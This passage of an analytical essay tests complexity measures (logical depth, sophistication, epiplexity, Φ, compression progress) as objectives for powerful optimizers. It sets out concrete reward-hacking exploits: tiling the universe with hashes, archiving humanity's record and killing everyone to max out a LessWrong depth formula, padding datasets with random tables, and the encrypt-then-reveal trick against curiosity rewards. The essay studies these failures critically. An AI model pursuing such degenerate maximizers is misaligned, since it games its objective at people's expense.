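A program that outputs the ledger has to include the payments, but it can leave out each nonce and search for it again. This saves about 79 bits per block, because only about one candidate in 2^79 works. (The nonce field holds only 32 bits, so miners also vary other parts of the block, and the saving is spread over all of them.) The shortest program therefore repeats all the mining. At the current difficulty, two weeks of mining, or 2,016 blocks, takes about 1.3 × 10^27 hashes, some 300 billion times the work in the 4,000 chains.

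Allowing extra bits erodes this depth faster than it does for hash chains. A program can store part of a nonce, and every bit it stores halves the search for that block. With s extra bits spread evenly over the 2,016 blocks, the depth is about

D_s ≈ 2,016 × 2^(79 − s/2,016) hashes.

Halving the work takes one bit per block, or 2,016 bits in all, compared with 512,000 bits for the 4,000 chains. Ten bits per block cut the work a thousandfold, and 79 bits per block, about 159,000 in all, remove nearly all of it. At a significance level of 1,000 bits, the two weeks of blocks still keep about 70% of their depth.

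The estimate also depends on the type of computer. Many processors can share the search for one nonce, so the ledger would be much shallower for a massively parallel machine. The machine would still have to work through the blocks in order, because each block contains the hash of the one before.

Calling the ledger deep also assumes that no mining method beats trial and error. Mining, unlike running a hash chain, is a search for a solution that is easy to check, so a fast general method for such searches would make the ledger shallow. OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm is too slow in practice to be that method.

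Mining does protect the ledger. To change an old payment, an attacker would have to redo the mining for that block and every later one, and do it faster than the other miners extend the ledger. Bitcoin shows that people can have a use for depth, but they use the difficulty of redoing the computation, and nobody wants the nonces for their own sake. A ledger that was equally hard to falsify without mining would serve its users just as well. If a ledger of invented payments were mined at the same difficulty, it would have the same depth as the real one.

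The changes in difficulty make it hard to believe that this depth is valuable in itself. The first blocks, in 2009, took about 2^32 hashes each, so if depth is the measure, one of today's blocks is worth 145 trillion of those first blocks. On 27 November 2026 the work per block rose by 7.61% because the previous 2,016 blocks had arrived in 13 days instead of 14. Two weeks earlier it had fallen by 9.13%. Neither change affected what a block can record.

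Zenil's (2018) review of approaches to ethics, *A Review and Introduction to New Aspects of Digital and Computational Approaches*, uses Bitcoin as an objection to the theory. Zenil argues that mining uses up natural resources and artificially increases the depth of the world "without any evident benefit". That goes too far, because mining secures the ledger for the people who use it. But the objection holds for any mining beyond what security requires, all of which would count toward depth. Miners also show how an industry responds when it is paid to hash. Each block earns 3.125 bitcoins, about $187,000 at the late-November price, and the network computes about 10^21 hashes a second.

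Zenil adds that if machines were better than people at producing depth, people would have no further value under the theory. A defender could reply that people might still increase depth in some way nobody can foresee. Zenil compares this reply to religious arguments from a greater plan, because it can be used against any example. The examples support the claim that depth is sometimes useful, but count against the claim that it is good in itself.

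### The first 2014 formula

The LessWrong proposals tie depth to humanity in particular. The first post, *Proposal*, asks what a "supercontroller", a machine with practically unlimited power to optimize, could maximize without ending human history. Its answer uses relative depth. D(x/w) is the time needed to compute x when the string w is available for free, counting only programs that w does not help to compress. Let u describe the universe at some future time and h describe humanity today, including its DNA, brains, culture and history. The formula is

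f(u) = D(u/h) / D(u).

The proposer wanted to reward futures that build on human history and penalize computation that ignores it, but the formula does the opposite. The score is 1 when h doesn't help compute u, because D(u/h) then equals D(u), and it drops below 1 when u builds on h, because having h saves work. The proposer realized this later in the discussion, after replying to the first attacks.

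A commenter called Manfred asked why the best future should contain people at all. The machine might overwrite a human brain so that its neurons encoded how long various programs run before they halt. The proposer answered that such a computation would raise D(u), the denominator, and lower the score. But the numerator would rise by just as much, because a description of humanity helps little in working out halting times, so the score would be close to 1.

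Manfred then suggested that the machine might use people as the moving parts of a giant computer. The proposer contrasted this with a world in which everyone makes ever more elaborate art about the human condition, and expected the computer to gain little because its results would not depend in any particular way on its parts being human. The formula actually gives the computer the higher score for that same reason. The art draws on human history, which makes it easier to compute from h and lowers its score.

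Manfred's third and most damaging attack uses a one-time pad, a string of random bits that a sender combines with a message using XOR. Anyone with the pad can recover the message, which looks like noise to everyone else. Suppose the machine masks the 4,000 digests with a million random bits from h, such as accidental details of human genomes, and then erases those details from the universe. What remains looks like noise, so D(u) is tiny. But it is very deep relative to h, because the shortest way to produce it from h is to compute all 4,000 chains and apply the mask. The score is enormous, although the proposer had said that it must lie between 0 and 1. The machine has to destroy part of the human record to get this score, because keeping the pad would reveal the digests and make D(u) large too.

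The proposer made two replies, and both fail. The first was that a random, shallow string y could not much change the depth of anything else, so D(x/y) would be about D(x). But in Bennett's example of coin tosses and their XOR with a deep string, each string is shallow but, as *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* notes, deep relative to the other. The second was that h was deep and therefore unlike a pad, but h can be deep and still contain plenty of random detail.

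Another commenter objected that nobody could use the formula to tell whether a future with a stubbed toe was worse than one without, so nobody could test it on a weak machine first. The same commenter worried that people might produce more depth when in pain, because pain would make them think frantically. The proposer claimed only that the formula would keep humanity in existence, and suggested that the difficulty of computing D(u) would slow the machine down. The commenter replied that the same is true of any function that is hard to optimize.

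### The second formula and the hashing attack

After one more failed attempt, the proposer reversed the idea. *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2* recommends maximizing

g(u) = D(u) − D(u/h),

which is the amount of computation that having h saves. To defend it, the post compares two futures of equal depth. In one, human life and culture continue for thousands of years. In the other, the machine turns everything into crystals and self-replicating "grey goo". A description of humanity helps in computing the first future but not the second. The first therefore has the lower D(u/h) and the higher score, and the second scores about zero. The post also answers the objection that human values are too complicated for a short formula, by pointing out that h would contain those values somewhere.

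One commenter replied that the machine would take h, apply an iterated hash function to it, and tile the universe with the result. Another compared this to key-stretching, in which a computer hashes a password many times to make each guess slow to check. The result is meant to be easy to compute for anyone who has h and practically impossible for anyone else. The proposer, unconvinced, pointed out that tiling would not help because copies add no depth. A commenter answered that the machine would keep hashing and not literally tile.

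The attack fails badly in its literal form. Suppose the machine hashes h to a 256-bit digest over a trillion steps and fills the universe with copies. Without h, the digest has no shorter description, so a program can store it directly and D(u) is tiny. With h, "hash h a trillion times" is a shorter description, and at a significance level of 100 bits the program that stores the digest is too long to count. D(u/h) is therefore a trillion hashes, and the score is minus a trillion.

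A more careful attacker would keep h and add many digests computed from it, using T steps of hashing. A program starting from nothing must first produce h and then do the hashing, so D(u) is about D(h) + T. A program starting from h needs only T steps. The score is therefore D(h), regardless of T.

The comparison with passwords fails because depth does not count the time needed to guess h. A program for u may contain a compressed description of h, and depth counts only the time needed to unpack that description and finish computing u.

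### The upper limit and the inert archive

The same argument limits the score of every future. Let p be the fastest program that counts for h, and let q be the fastest that counts for turning h into u. Running p and then q produces u in about D(h) + D(u/h) steps. The joined program counts towards D(u) as long as it is not too compressible. If p and q are both close to the shortest possible, it cannot be, because it produces h as well as u, and the shortest description of the pair is about as long as the shortest description of h plus the shortest description of u given h. (If p and q contain extra random bits, one can choose these independently, so that joining the programs creates no redundancy.) It follows that

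D(u) ≤ D(h) + D(u/h), approximately, and so g(u) ≤ D(h), approximately.

If depth were defined using only programs close to the shortest for u, the limit would hold only if the route through h were nearly the shortest way to describe u. That is true if u still contains h but may be false if it does not. Bennett's final definition requires only that the program itself be hard to compress, so the limit holds whether or not u still contains h.

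The proposer had already written a rough version of it in a comment under the first post: D(x) > D(x/w) > D(x) − D(w). Rearranging the second inequality, with u for x and h for w, gives g(u) < D(h). The second formula appeared shortly afterwards in the same thread, but nobody seems to have connected it with the inequality.

The machine can easily reach the limit by storing a copy of h on an indestructible disk, killing everyone and leaving the rest of the universe blank. Copying and padding hardly change depth, so D(u) is about D(h). Anyone who already has h can produce the copy almost at once, so D(u/h) is about zero. This universe therefore scores about D(h), and no future with life in it can score noticeably higher. A civilization that lost some of its records could score lower.

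| Future | D(u) | D(u/h) | First formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inert copy of h | D(h) | About 0 | About 0 | D(h) |
| Copy of h, plus T steps of hashing applied to it | D(h) + T | T | T / (D(h) + T) | D(h) |
| Civilization that keeps h and continues from it for T steps | D(h) + T | T | T / (D(h) + T) | D(h) |
| h erased, T steps of unrelated hashing | T | T | 1 | 0 |
| Deep digests masked with random bits from h, h erased | About 0 | T | Enormous | −T |

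The second and third rows are identical, so each formula gives a thriving civilization the same score as a hash chain. The second formula at least penalizes erasing h and doesn't reward endless hashing, but it does this by making everything that happens after h irrelevant to the score.

Commenters described scenarios similar to the archive but did not derive the limit. Under the first post, one asked why the machine could not scan everyone's brain, lock the data in a secure facility and kill every living person. The proposer answered that starting afresh would waste the computation humanity had already done, but also compared preserving people until a safer time to cryogenic freezing and counted this as "maintaining human existence". Under the second post, a commenter imagined people in stasis pods while the machine superheated the moon. The proposer replied that heat adds entropy, not depth,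 then offered a stronger version in which the machine freezes humanity and fills space with fractal grey goo. The proposer estimated that D(u/h) would then be about D(u) − D(h), which gives the maximum score.

Another commenter asked why anyone who could specify h would need the formula, when they could order the machine to keep h in existence. The proposer answered that a broad description of everything that might matter was easier to write than a definition of what is essential about humanity. Even if so, the simpler order could use the same broad description. The formula requires nothing more than this order does, since an archive earns the maximum score.

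### Where the limit fails

The limit can fail if all three depths use the same significance level. The joined program may be compressible by as many bits as p and q together, plus a small logarithmic term, so D(u) needs a level about twice as high as the others. Suppose the level is 200 bits throughout, and u is the million-bit stretched digest described earlier, which takes a chain of a trillion hashes and then about 4,000 more to stretch the final digest. Suppose h is shallow but happens to contain the first 100 bits of that final digest. Without h, a program that skips the chain must store all 256 bits of the digest, which exceeds the 200 allowed, so D(u) is a trillion hashes. With h, the program can store just the other 156 bits and do only the stretching, so D(u/h) falls to about 4,000 hashes. The score is then nearly a trillion hashes, far above D(h). But an optimizer would have little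 chance to exploit this, because the machine cannot add such a fragment to h once the programmers have fixed h.

The proposer also offered a variant that replaces the fastest program's running time with a weighted average of the running times of all programs that output u. Under the usual weights, which halve with every extra bit of length, the average is infinite for every string. Any program can be made slightly longer so that it first waits for an enormous time, and the longest possible wait grows with program length faster than any computable function, and so much faster than the weights shrink. The variant then subtracts infinity from infinity. Using only the fastest program avoids this because adding a wait makes a program slower.

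A practical estimator could make the hashing attack work again. The limit relies on programs that contain a compressed description of h, which may be far too slow to find or to unpack. The estimator might instead measure how long it takes to reproduce u by search when h is missing. Testing each guess at h would take the full T steps of hashing, which is the purpose of key-stretching, so the machine could raise its score indefinitely by hashing for longer.

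## Constructed objects: sophistication, epiplexity and integrated information

Hash chains score highly on logical depth because depth counts running time. The main alternatives to depth either ignore running time or limit it, so hash chains score poorly on them. But the object that scores highest on each alternative is usually different in kind from the objects that made the measure attractive.

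### Information shared between distant parts

The mutual information of two strings is the number of bits that a joint description saves over two separate ones:

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y).

One rival measure that Bennett rejected was the mutual information between distant parts of an object, which ranks a living thing far above a crystal. Bennett points out that any two cells of an organism carry the same genome, including its "frozen accidents", features that could just as well have evolved differently. He estimated that distant parts of a higher organism therefore share at least a hundred million bits. A crystal is orderly throughout, but its distant parts share little beyond the position and orientation of the lattice. In a crystal of N atoms, heat blurs the orientation, leaving only about log N bits of information, or 80 bits for 10^24 atoms.

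Two strings cannot share more information than either contains. Two strings of a million bits each can therefore share at most about a million bits, and an optimizer can reach that maximum by tossing a coin a million times and writing the result down twice. Copying a gigabyte of random data takes seconds and gives eight billion shared bits, 80 times Bennett's minimum for an organism.

Bennett's own counterexamples were physical. Besides the smashed glass, he imagined using enzymes to copy random, biologically meaningless DNA and then stirring the solution. Many molecules in one spoonful of this soup have copies in the next, so two spoonfuls contain much less than twice the entropy of one. The glass and the soup both get a large score within moments, which violates the slow growth law. The soup is the more damaging example because an organism's cells also get their score from copied DNA, so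 the measure does not distinguish a genome that builds an animal from one that does nothing.

### Sophistication

A better formula would separate an object's pattern from its incidental details. Moshe Koppel proposed sophistication for this purpose in 1988. It uses two-part descriptions, in which the first part gives a model and the second picks out the object from everything the model allows. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) describes the model as a finite set of strings and the second part as an identifier within the set.

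If a biased coin is tossed a million times and comes up heads exactly 100,000 times, a good model of the tosses is the set of all million-bit strings with 100,000 ones. The model takes only a line or two of code. Picking one string from the set takes about 469,000 bits, and the tosses almost certainly have no shorter description. Grünwald and Vitányi define the meaningful information in the data as what such a model captures, and treat the rest as accidental noise.

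Sophistication is the length of the model in the best such description. Its formal definition uses programs in place of sets:

soph_c(x) = min { |p| : p is total, U(p, d) = x for some d, and |p| + |d| ≤ K(x) + c }.

Here p is the model, d is the remaining data, and c is a significance level, as in the definition of depth. A total program halts on every input. Without this condition, p could always be a small interpreter that runs whatever program d contains, and every string would have the same tiny score. An interpreter is not total, because some programs never halt.

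The biased coin tosses have almost no sophistication. p is a short program that goes through the million-bit strings with 100,000 ones in order, and d is the 469,000-bit number that gives the position of the tosses in that order. The 4,000 hash chains also have very little sophistication. A program can always produce the whole string with d empty, so a string's sophistication never exceeds its Kolmogorov complexity by more than a constant, and the full description of the chains takes only a few thousand bits. Running the chains a thousand times longer adds about ten bits to that description, because only the number of repetitions in the program changes.

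Highly sophisticated strings exist. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* notes that a diagonal argument proves this, and one version of the argument resembles Bennett's construction of a deep string. Consider every pair of a program of up to 990,000 bits and a piece of data whose combined length is at most 999,900 bits. Let T be the longest running time among the pairs whose program is total. Now run every pair for T steps, whether or not its program is total. There are far fewer pairs than million-bit strings, so some of these strings never appear as output. Let x be the first missing string.

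Given the slowest total program, one can compute T and then find x, so K(x) is at most 990,000 bits plus a few thousand for the instructions. But no total program of up to 990,000 bits can serve as a model for x within the permitted length, so at significance levels up to a few thousand bits, the sophistication of x is more than 990,000 bits, nearly the maximum for a string of its length.

### A measure that nobody can cheat

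No short program can print x, however long it runs, because x would then have low Kolmogorov complexity and so low sophistication. Giving the program random bits does not help much. Suppose a short program q, with some fixed time limit, turns coin tosses into a string y. One could in principle calculate the probability P(y) of every output. This gives a two-part description of y, with q as the model and about log 1/P(y) bits to pick out y. The chance that y has a description more than k bits shorter than log 1/P(y) is at most about 2^−k. So at a significance level a little above |q| + k, the sophistication of y is almost certainly no more than about the length of q.

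An optimizer that starts with a short program and a supply of random bits therefore cannot make a sophisticated string in feasible time, except by extraordinary luck. It also could not recognize one, because a theorem of Gregory Chaitin implies that, in any given formal system, nobody can prove that a particular string's sophistication exceeds a certain constant. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* puts this constant at no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines.

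Evolution may face the same limit. If a short program with access to random bits could simulate the laws of physics, the argument applies to everything those laws have produced. The model for a genome would consist of the laws, the starting conditions and an instruction to simulate a few billion years. All the frozen accidents would go into the data. A tiger would then be no more sophisticated than a cup of coffee with milk in it, and might well be only as sophisticated as a hash chain. The conclusion would fail if physics were not computable, or if the starting conditions needed a very long description, but neither would make the score depend on anything biological.

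There is also no reason to want the strings that do score highly. The string x is just the first one missing from an enormous list, and it would look like noise to any real observer. Sophistication therefore has degenerate maximizers, as depth does. It is safe from an optimizer only because nobody can make these strings, and its scores do not distinguish living things from forgeries.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* cites proofs that sophistication and depth become equivalent when one rescales depth using the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time that any halting program of a given length can run. This function grows faster than any computable one. On this scale, the 4 × 10^15 hashes in the chains correspond to at most a few thousand bits, and so do four billion years of chemistry if a short program can simulate them.

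The simplest way to repair the definition with a time limit fails. Suppose K(x) is replaced with the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. The forbidden interpreter can then be given a timer, so that it runs the program in d for t steps and prints a zero if the program has not finished. This version always halts, so it counts as total and can serve as the model for every string. Every string then has the same small sophistication.

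### Epiplexity

Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", applies the time limit to a model that assigns probabilities. Let X be a random source of data, usually a whole dataset. Among all programs P that can calculate probabilities and draw samples within time T, take the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the model in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to specify the data given the model. For the best model, the first term is the epiplexity S_T(X) and the second is the time-bounded entropy H_T(X).

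Random data has low epiplexity because a one-line model, "all strings are equally likely", does as well as any. Repetitive data also has a short model. Epiplexity improves on depth mainly in how it handles pseudorandom data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* proves that the output of a cryptographically secure generator has almost constant epiplexity for any observer limited to polynomial time. Such an observer cannot find the pattern, so it can do no better than treat the output as coin tosses. If SHA-256 behaves like such a generator, hashed output counts as noise and has almost no epiplexity, even though it is the most effective way to fake depth.

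Nobody can search all programs, so in practice one trains neural networks. The simpler estimator, prequential coding, uses the learner's loss, the number of bits by which each new example surprises it. Let P_i be the network just before it sees example Z_i, and P_M the network at the end of training. Then

|P| ≈ Σ [log 1/P_i(Z_i) − log 1/P_M(Z_i)].

Epiplexity can be estimated as the area between a model's training loss curve and its final loss. Noise gives no area because the loss never falls. Trivial data gives little because the loss falls at once. Data that the model learns steadily over a long time gives a large area.

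A stricter estimator, requential coding, trains a second network on samples from the first and adds up how much their predictions differ during training. This yields an actual code for the second network, but takes two to ten times as long as prequential coding. Prequential estimates are usually several times larger, though the two methods tend to rank datasets in the same order.

The experiments mostly agree with intuition. Some used cellular automata, rows of cells that repeatedly update according to their neighbors' states. A network had to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead. Rule 15, which is periodic, had little epiplexity or entropy. Rule 30, which looks random, had the maximum entropy and no epiplexity. Rule 54, which produces moving patterns that collide, had a lot of epiplexity. Among natural datasets of equal size, web text had the most epiplexity, chess games came second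 and small images had the least. Over 99% of the information in the images was random.

Epiplexity also depends on the observer and on the format of the data. When networks had to predict rule 54 over 64 steps, epiplexity rose with the computing budget up to a point, then dropped abruptly. The drop probably occurred because the networks had enough compute to simulate the rule step by step and no longer had to learn how its patterns behave. Maximizing epiplexity therefore requires choosing a budget first, just as maximizing depth requires choosing a significance level.

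Hiding or reordering information can also raise the score. In one experiment, the network had to predict four steps of rule 30 on 32 cells, with up to five cells removed from the input. Epiplexity grew as more cells went missing, because the network had to learn to infer them. In another experiment, networks were trained on chess games with the final position placed before the moves instead of after. This made the games harder to predict and raised their epiplexity. After further training, the networks that had seen the position first were much better at judging who was ahead than those that had seen the moves first, but no better at chess puzzles.

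*From Entropy to Epiplexity* states that epiplexity measures the amount of structural information "irrespective of its content", and that what a model learns may or may not matter for a given task.

### A random table of a million entries

Even a simple dataset can have a lot of structure that is of little use. Suppose a table has a million entries, each a random byte, for a total of eight million bits. Each of 100 million examples records the number and contents of an entry picked at random, so each entry appears about 100 times. The entry numbers are random and take about 20 bits each, or two billion bits in all. After seeing an entry once, a learner can predict its contents perfectly whenever its number appears again.

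Sophistication counts the table as noise. The model is a short program that reads a table and a list of entry numbers and prints the examples. The table and the list both go into the data. No description is much shorter than this one, so the dataset's sophistication is at most a few hundred bits.

The loss-curve estimator counts the table as structure. A learner with perfect memory has a loss of eight bits the first time it sees each entry and zero after that. The trained learner would have had zero loss even the first time, so the area under the curve is eight million bits, exactly the size of the table. A network that had to see each entry ten times before learning anything about it would give an area of 80 million bits, ten times the information the table contains.

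The stricter estimator gives no protection, because it produces a code for the trained network, and a network that has memorized the table contains eight million random bits, which no code can compress. If the network's weights stay fixed after training, leaving the table out would make the total code longer, because it would need eight bits for each of the 100 million examples instead of for each of the million table entries.

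The formal definition is harder to apply, because two kinds of program do almost equally well. One stores the table in advance, while the other starts with an empty table and fills it in as it reads the data, using eight bits for each entry when it first appears. The eight million bits count toward the model in the first program and toward the entropy in the second, but the totals differ only by a few lines of code. Since the definition picks the program with the lowest total, a difference of a few dozen bits can decide whether the epiplexity is eight million bits or a few hundred.

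| Method | Structure | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Sophistication | A few hundred bits | Table and entry numbers |
| Epiplexity, if storing the table gives the lower total | 8 million bits | Entry numbers |
| Epiplexity, if learning it along the way gives the lower total | A few hundred bits | Table and entry numbers |
| Loss curve, perfect memory | 8 million bits | Entry numbers |
| Loss curve, ten looks per entry | 80 million bits | Entry numbers |

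With only five million examples, the tie would disappear because about 6,700 entries would never come up. The program that learns along the way would save about 54,000 bits by not encoding those entries, and the table would count as noise.

Bennett's first definition of depth had a similar instability, which he removed by allowing a margin. Sophistication has such a margin, c, and takes the shortest model within it, but epiplexity has none. Adding one would settle the case of the table but might reclassify some genuine structure as noise. A short program can start with an untrained network and train it while reading a library, so everything the network learns counts as entropy. For text, this probably takes many more bits than storing a trained network, since the requential estimate of the stored network is usually several times smaller than the area under the loss curve. If so, a modest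 margin would not reclassify the structure in text.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* proves that high-epiplexity data exists using a construction much like the random table. The proof takes a pseudorandom function with a fixed random key and shows that no very short model can predict the function's output. The model that does predict it stores the key. The proof guarantees only that epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which is very little, but the only structure in its example is the random key.

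A forger could make the table as large as the learner's memory allows. The paper uses published measurements of how a network's loss falls with more data to derive a formula for a dataset's epiplexity when computing power is unlimited. For a trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), the formula gives about 9 × 10^10 bits. A table of 12 billion random bytes contains more than that. A dataset of a trillion single-byte tokens could show each entry in the table about 14 times. For a learner that memorized entries at first sight, this dataset would have higher epiplexity than a trillion tokens of human writing.

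The forger can also make the dataset without random bytes. If each entry is the end of a long hash chain that starts from the entry's number, a program of a few thousand bits can generate the whole dataset, but an observer without time to run the chains would still have to memorize the table. Hashed output can score as structure when the same digests repeat, though it scores nothing when each digest appears once.

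A defender could reply that memorizing arbitrary facts is a large part of learning. The sound of the word "dog" doesn't suggest a dog, and a telephone directory is close to a random table, yet people gain something by learning a vocabulary or owning a directory. This is a good reply to the claim that a table can never be structure. But a directory is useful because its numbers reach people, and replacing every number with a random one would make it useless while leaving its epiplexity unchanged.

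### Epiplexity as a target

Researchers have already used epiplexity as a goal. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, first trained a separate language model on each of five large collections of text and code. Models trained on collections with higher epiplexity did better on seven standard tests (correlation 0.88). With only five collections, this result is suggestive at best.

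They then built a selector that repeatedly predicts which kinds of text would add the most epiplexity and trains the model on more of them. They compared it with ordinary sampling and with ADO, an earlier method that favors text on which the loss is falling quickly.

| Model size | Ordinary sampling | ADO | Maximizing epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 38.7% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
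| 1.3 billion parameters | 42.2% | 42.8% | 43.3% |

The figures are average accuracy on ten tests. The small model did no better than with ADO, and the larger one gained half a percentage point. This is good evidence that epiplexity works under mild selection. The result is only weak evidence about stronger optimization, because the selector could only choose among 30 existing collections of text, none of them a random table.

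In a second experiment, which gave the optimizer more freedom, Su and colleagues trained a generator to write the data itself and rewarded it according to how much a learner's loss fell on a store of the generator's past output. Learners trained on this data did better on GLUE, a set of language tests, than learners trained on text from the same generator without the reward. So this level of optimization still produced useful data. But the reward does not measure usefulness. A generator that kept quoting from a fixed random table would also earn the reward, since the learner's loss on the stored quotations would fall as it memorized them. Su and colleagues mention the closely related danger that a generator rewarded only for challenging the learner may drift toward outputs that the learner memorizes without gaining general skill. Other researchers guard against this with external checks,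 such as running the generated code. Su and colleagues instead use the store of past output, which would not exclude the table.

Measuring usefulness directly can avoid the problem. In *PRECOCIAL*, Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026) had a language model rewrite a program that generates abstract training data. They scored each version by training a small network on its output, training the network further on real text or code, and measuring how well it then predicted more of the same. On encyclopedia articles, the network's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5.28 with data from the final program, 5.47 with data from a hand-written program, and 5.60 with no artificial data. On one of the two collections of computer code, the artificial data made no difference.

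A random table should score badly on this test, because knowing it does not help anyone predict an encyclopedia. But the score now measures how well the data prepares one kind of network for one chosen dataset, rather than richness in general.

### Integrated information

Integrated information theory raises the same problem, and a defender of its formula has openly accepted the strange result. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed the theory to explain consciousness. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that it is more than the sum of its parts, and Φ (phi) is the measure of this. Mutual information measures what the parts have in common, while Φ depends on how they affect each other now. Bennett's fragments of glass share a great deal of information, but once separated they no longer influence each other, so together they have no Φ.

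In an early version of the theory, one calculates Φ by cutting the system in two, setting all the elements on one side at random, and counting how many bits of uncertainty this causes in the next state of the other side. One then does the same in the other direction and adds the two figures. Φ is the total for the weakest cut, which is the one with the lowest total relative to the size of the smaller side. A system made of two independent halves scores zero, because with a cut between them, neither side affects the other.

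In a 2014 blog post, *Why I Am Not an Integrated Information Theorist*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that some very simple circuits can have arbitrarily large Φ. One example is a square grid of XOR gates, each of which outputs 1 if an odd number of its neighbors are 1, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the grid has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The weakest cut runs roughly down the middle and separates 1,000 pairs of neighboring gates. If the left half is random, each of the 1,000 gates just right of the cut receives one random bit, so the right half gains 1,000 bits of uncertainty. Likewise, a random right half adds 1,000 bits of uncertainty to the left half, so Φ is about 2,000 bits. Doubling the number of rows and columns doubles Φ. Nobody has calculated Φ for a human brain, but whatever the figure is, a large enough grid exceeds it.

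The arrangement of the gates affects Φ more than their number. If the same million gates stood in a single row, cutting the row in the middle would separate only one pair, and Φ would be about two bits. In an expander graph, each element has only a few connections, but any way of dividing the network cuts a number of connections proportional to the size of the smaller side. With XOR gates at the nodes of such a graph, Φ grows in proportion to the number of gates, but in a grid it grows only with the square root of that number. Circuits like this occur in ordinary error-correcting codes, and Aaronson thought it absurd that a device for checking errors could be far more conscious than any person.

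Tononi accepted the result rather than change the formula. His reply, *Why Scott Should Stare at a Blank Wall and Reconsider*, argues that a large enough grid would be conscious and that intuition is a poor guide to unfamiliar systems. He thinks the theory should be judged by how well it fits the basic features of experience and the evidence from brains. One of his examples is the cerebellum, which has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but seems to contribute little to consciousness. According to the theory, this is because the cerebellum is divided into many nearly independent modules.

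He also tries to make the idea of a conscious grid seem less strange. Someone staring at a blank wall still experiences an extended space in which every point has neighbors. The visual areas of the cortex are laid out somewhat like grids, so perhaps a grid of simple elements is just what it takes to experience empty space.

Aaronson answered that people can test a theory of consciousness only against clear cases. He saw no reason to think that a formula measures what people mean by "consciousness" if it implies that a grid of XOR gates is more conscious than a person.

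Tononi's position is consistent, and intuitions about unfamiliar objects have often been wrong. But accepting that the grid is conscious weakens the evidence for the theory. The findings about the cerebellum and other parts of the brain depend on people reporting their experience or showing it in their behavior. A grid can do neither, so no observation of it could show that the theory is wrong about it. The theory may hold for brains but not for grids, just as a measure can work well on familiar objects and fail on the ones an optimizer would build.

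The practical consequences are worse than for a hash chain. If a defender of logical depth decides that hash chains are valuable, the result is some wasted electricity. But many people think that conscious beings have moral claims, and if the strength of those claims rose with Φ, an optimizer would have reason to turn everything it could reach, including people, into expander graphs.

Even if we accept that the grid is conscious, Φ still fails as a measure of richness. Tononi compares the grid's experience to looking at a blank wall, which is about as plain as an experience can be. Yet a large enough grid has more Φ than a person reading a novel or listening to a symphony.

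## Compression progress and the encrypted data stream

Epiplexity and sophistication score data, but compression progress scores a learner for finding shorter descriptions of data it already has. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber uses this measure to explain curiosity in babies and robots, and what people enjoy in science, art, music and jokes. He had been building approximations of it into artificial agents since the early 1990s as a reward for them to maximize, so unlike logical depth, it was an optimization target from the start.

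### The bits that a better model saves

The agent stores everything it observes and keeps looking for a shorter way to write it down. Let h be its history so far, and let C(p, h) be the number of bits it needs to reproduce h with the compressor p, including the bits that describe p. When the learner replaces an old compressor with a new one, it earns

r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h).

Suppose a learner can write its record of falling objects in 600,000 bits. It then discovers a law of gravity that takes 1,000 bits to state and shortens the record to 400,000 bits, including the law. Its reward is the 200,000 bits saved. Watching more objects fall in the same way earns it no further reward, because it has already made that saving.

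Schmidhuber's two examples of boring data are a dark room and a screen full of white noise. The dark room is predictable almost at once, so a compressor soon can't shorten the data any further. The noise stays unpredictable, so no new compressor does better on it than the old one. Schmidhuber's first curious agents, in 1990, earned reward for prediction errors and could have watched the noise forever. In 1991 he switched to rewarding improvements in prediction, which removes this problem.

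Schmidhuber requires that both compressors be tested on the same history. If the old compressor were tested only on the old data and the new one on the old data plus the latest observation, every observation would reduce the agent's reward, and the agent would do best to observe as little as possible, for example by staying in the dark.

Adding up the rewards over a lifetime shows what a maximizer would look for. Nearly all the terms cancel, which leaves

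total reward ≈ (sum of what each observation cost on arrival) − (cost of the whole history at the end).

Noise takes many bits to encode both when it arrives and at the end, and darkness takes few bits at both points, so neither earns any reward. The data that earns the most takes many bits to encode when it arrives but few at the end.

This formula also handles the table of a million random bytes better than epiplexity's loss-curve estimator, because it subtracts the size of the final model. A learner with perfect memory uses eight million bits to encode the entries as they arrive and still needs eight million bits to store them at the end, so it scores zero. But a learner that needed to see each entry ten times would score about 72 million bits because it learned slowly.

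### The exchange at the 2009 Singularity Summit

Schmidhuber presented the idea in 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of artificial intelligence. An attendee's report in Discover lists the talk as "Compression Progress: The Algorithmic Principle Behind Curiosity, Creativity, Art, Science, Music, Humor". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, was in the audience, and by his account Schmidhuber recommended giving an AI the goal of compression gain because this would lead it to do science and create art.

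Yudkowsky objected during the questions that such a machine would do better by building a device that would encrypt a highly regular stream of ones and zeros with a randomly chosen secret key, show the machine the result, and then reveal the key.

Suppose the stream is a gigabyte of zeros, or 8 × 10^9 bits, and the device encrypts it with AES, a standard cipher, under a 128-bit key. The output looks random to anyone without the key. The learner can't compress it, so storing it takes 8 × 10^9 bits. Trying every key would take about 10^19 years at a trillion keys a second. Once the device reveals the key, the learner can replace the whole gigabyte with "a gigabyte of zeros, encrypted with AES under this key". That description takes a few hundred bits, plus a few thousand more the first time if the learner doesn't already have a program for AES. The reward is almost exactly 8 × 10^9 bits.

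The device can then pick a fresh key and start again. A song becomes boring because the listener learns it, but a learner who knows everything about the device except the next key still can't compress the next gigabyte, so each round yields as much compression progress as the first.

Schmidhuber estimates that a brain could store a lifetime of sensory input at about 10^5 bits a second for 3 × 10^9 seconds, or 3 × 10^14 bits. A device producing a gigabyte a second, which is feasible on an ordinary computer, would give the learner that many bits of reward in about ten and a half hours. The learner's compressed record of the whole session would fit in about a megabyte.

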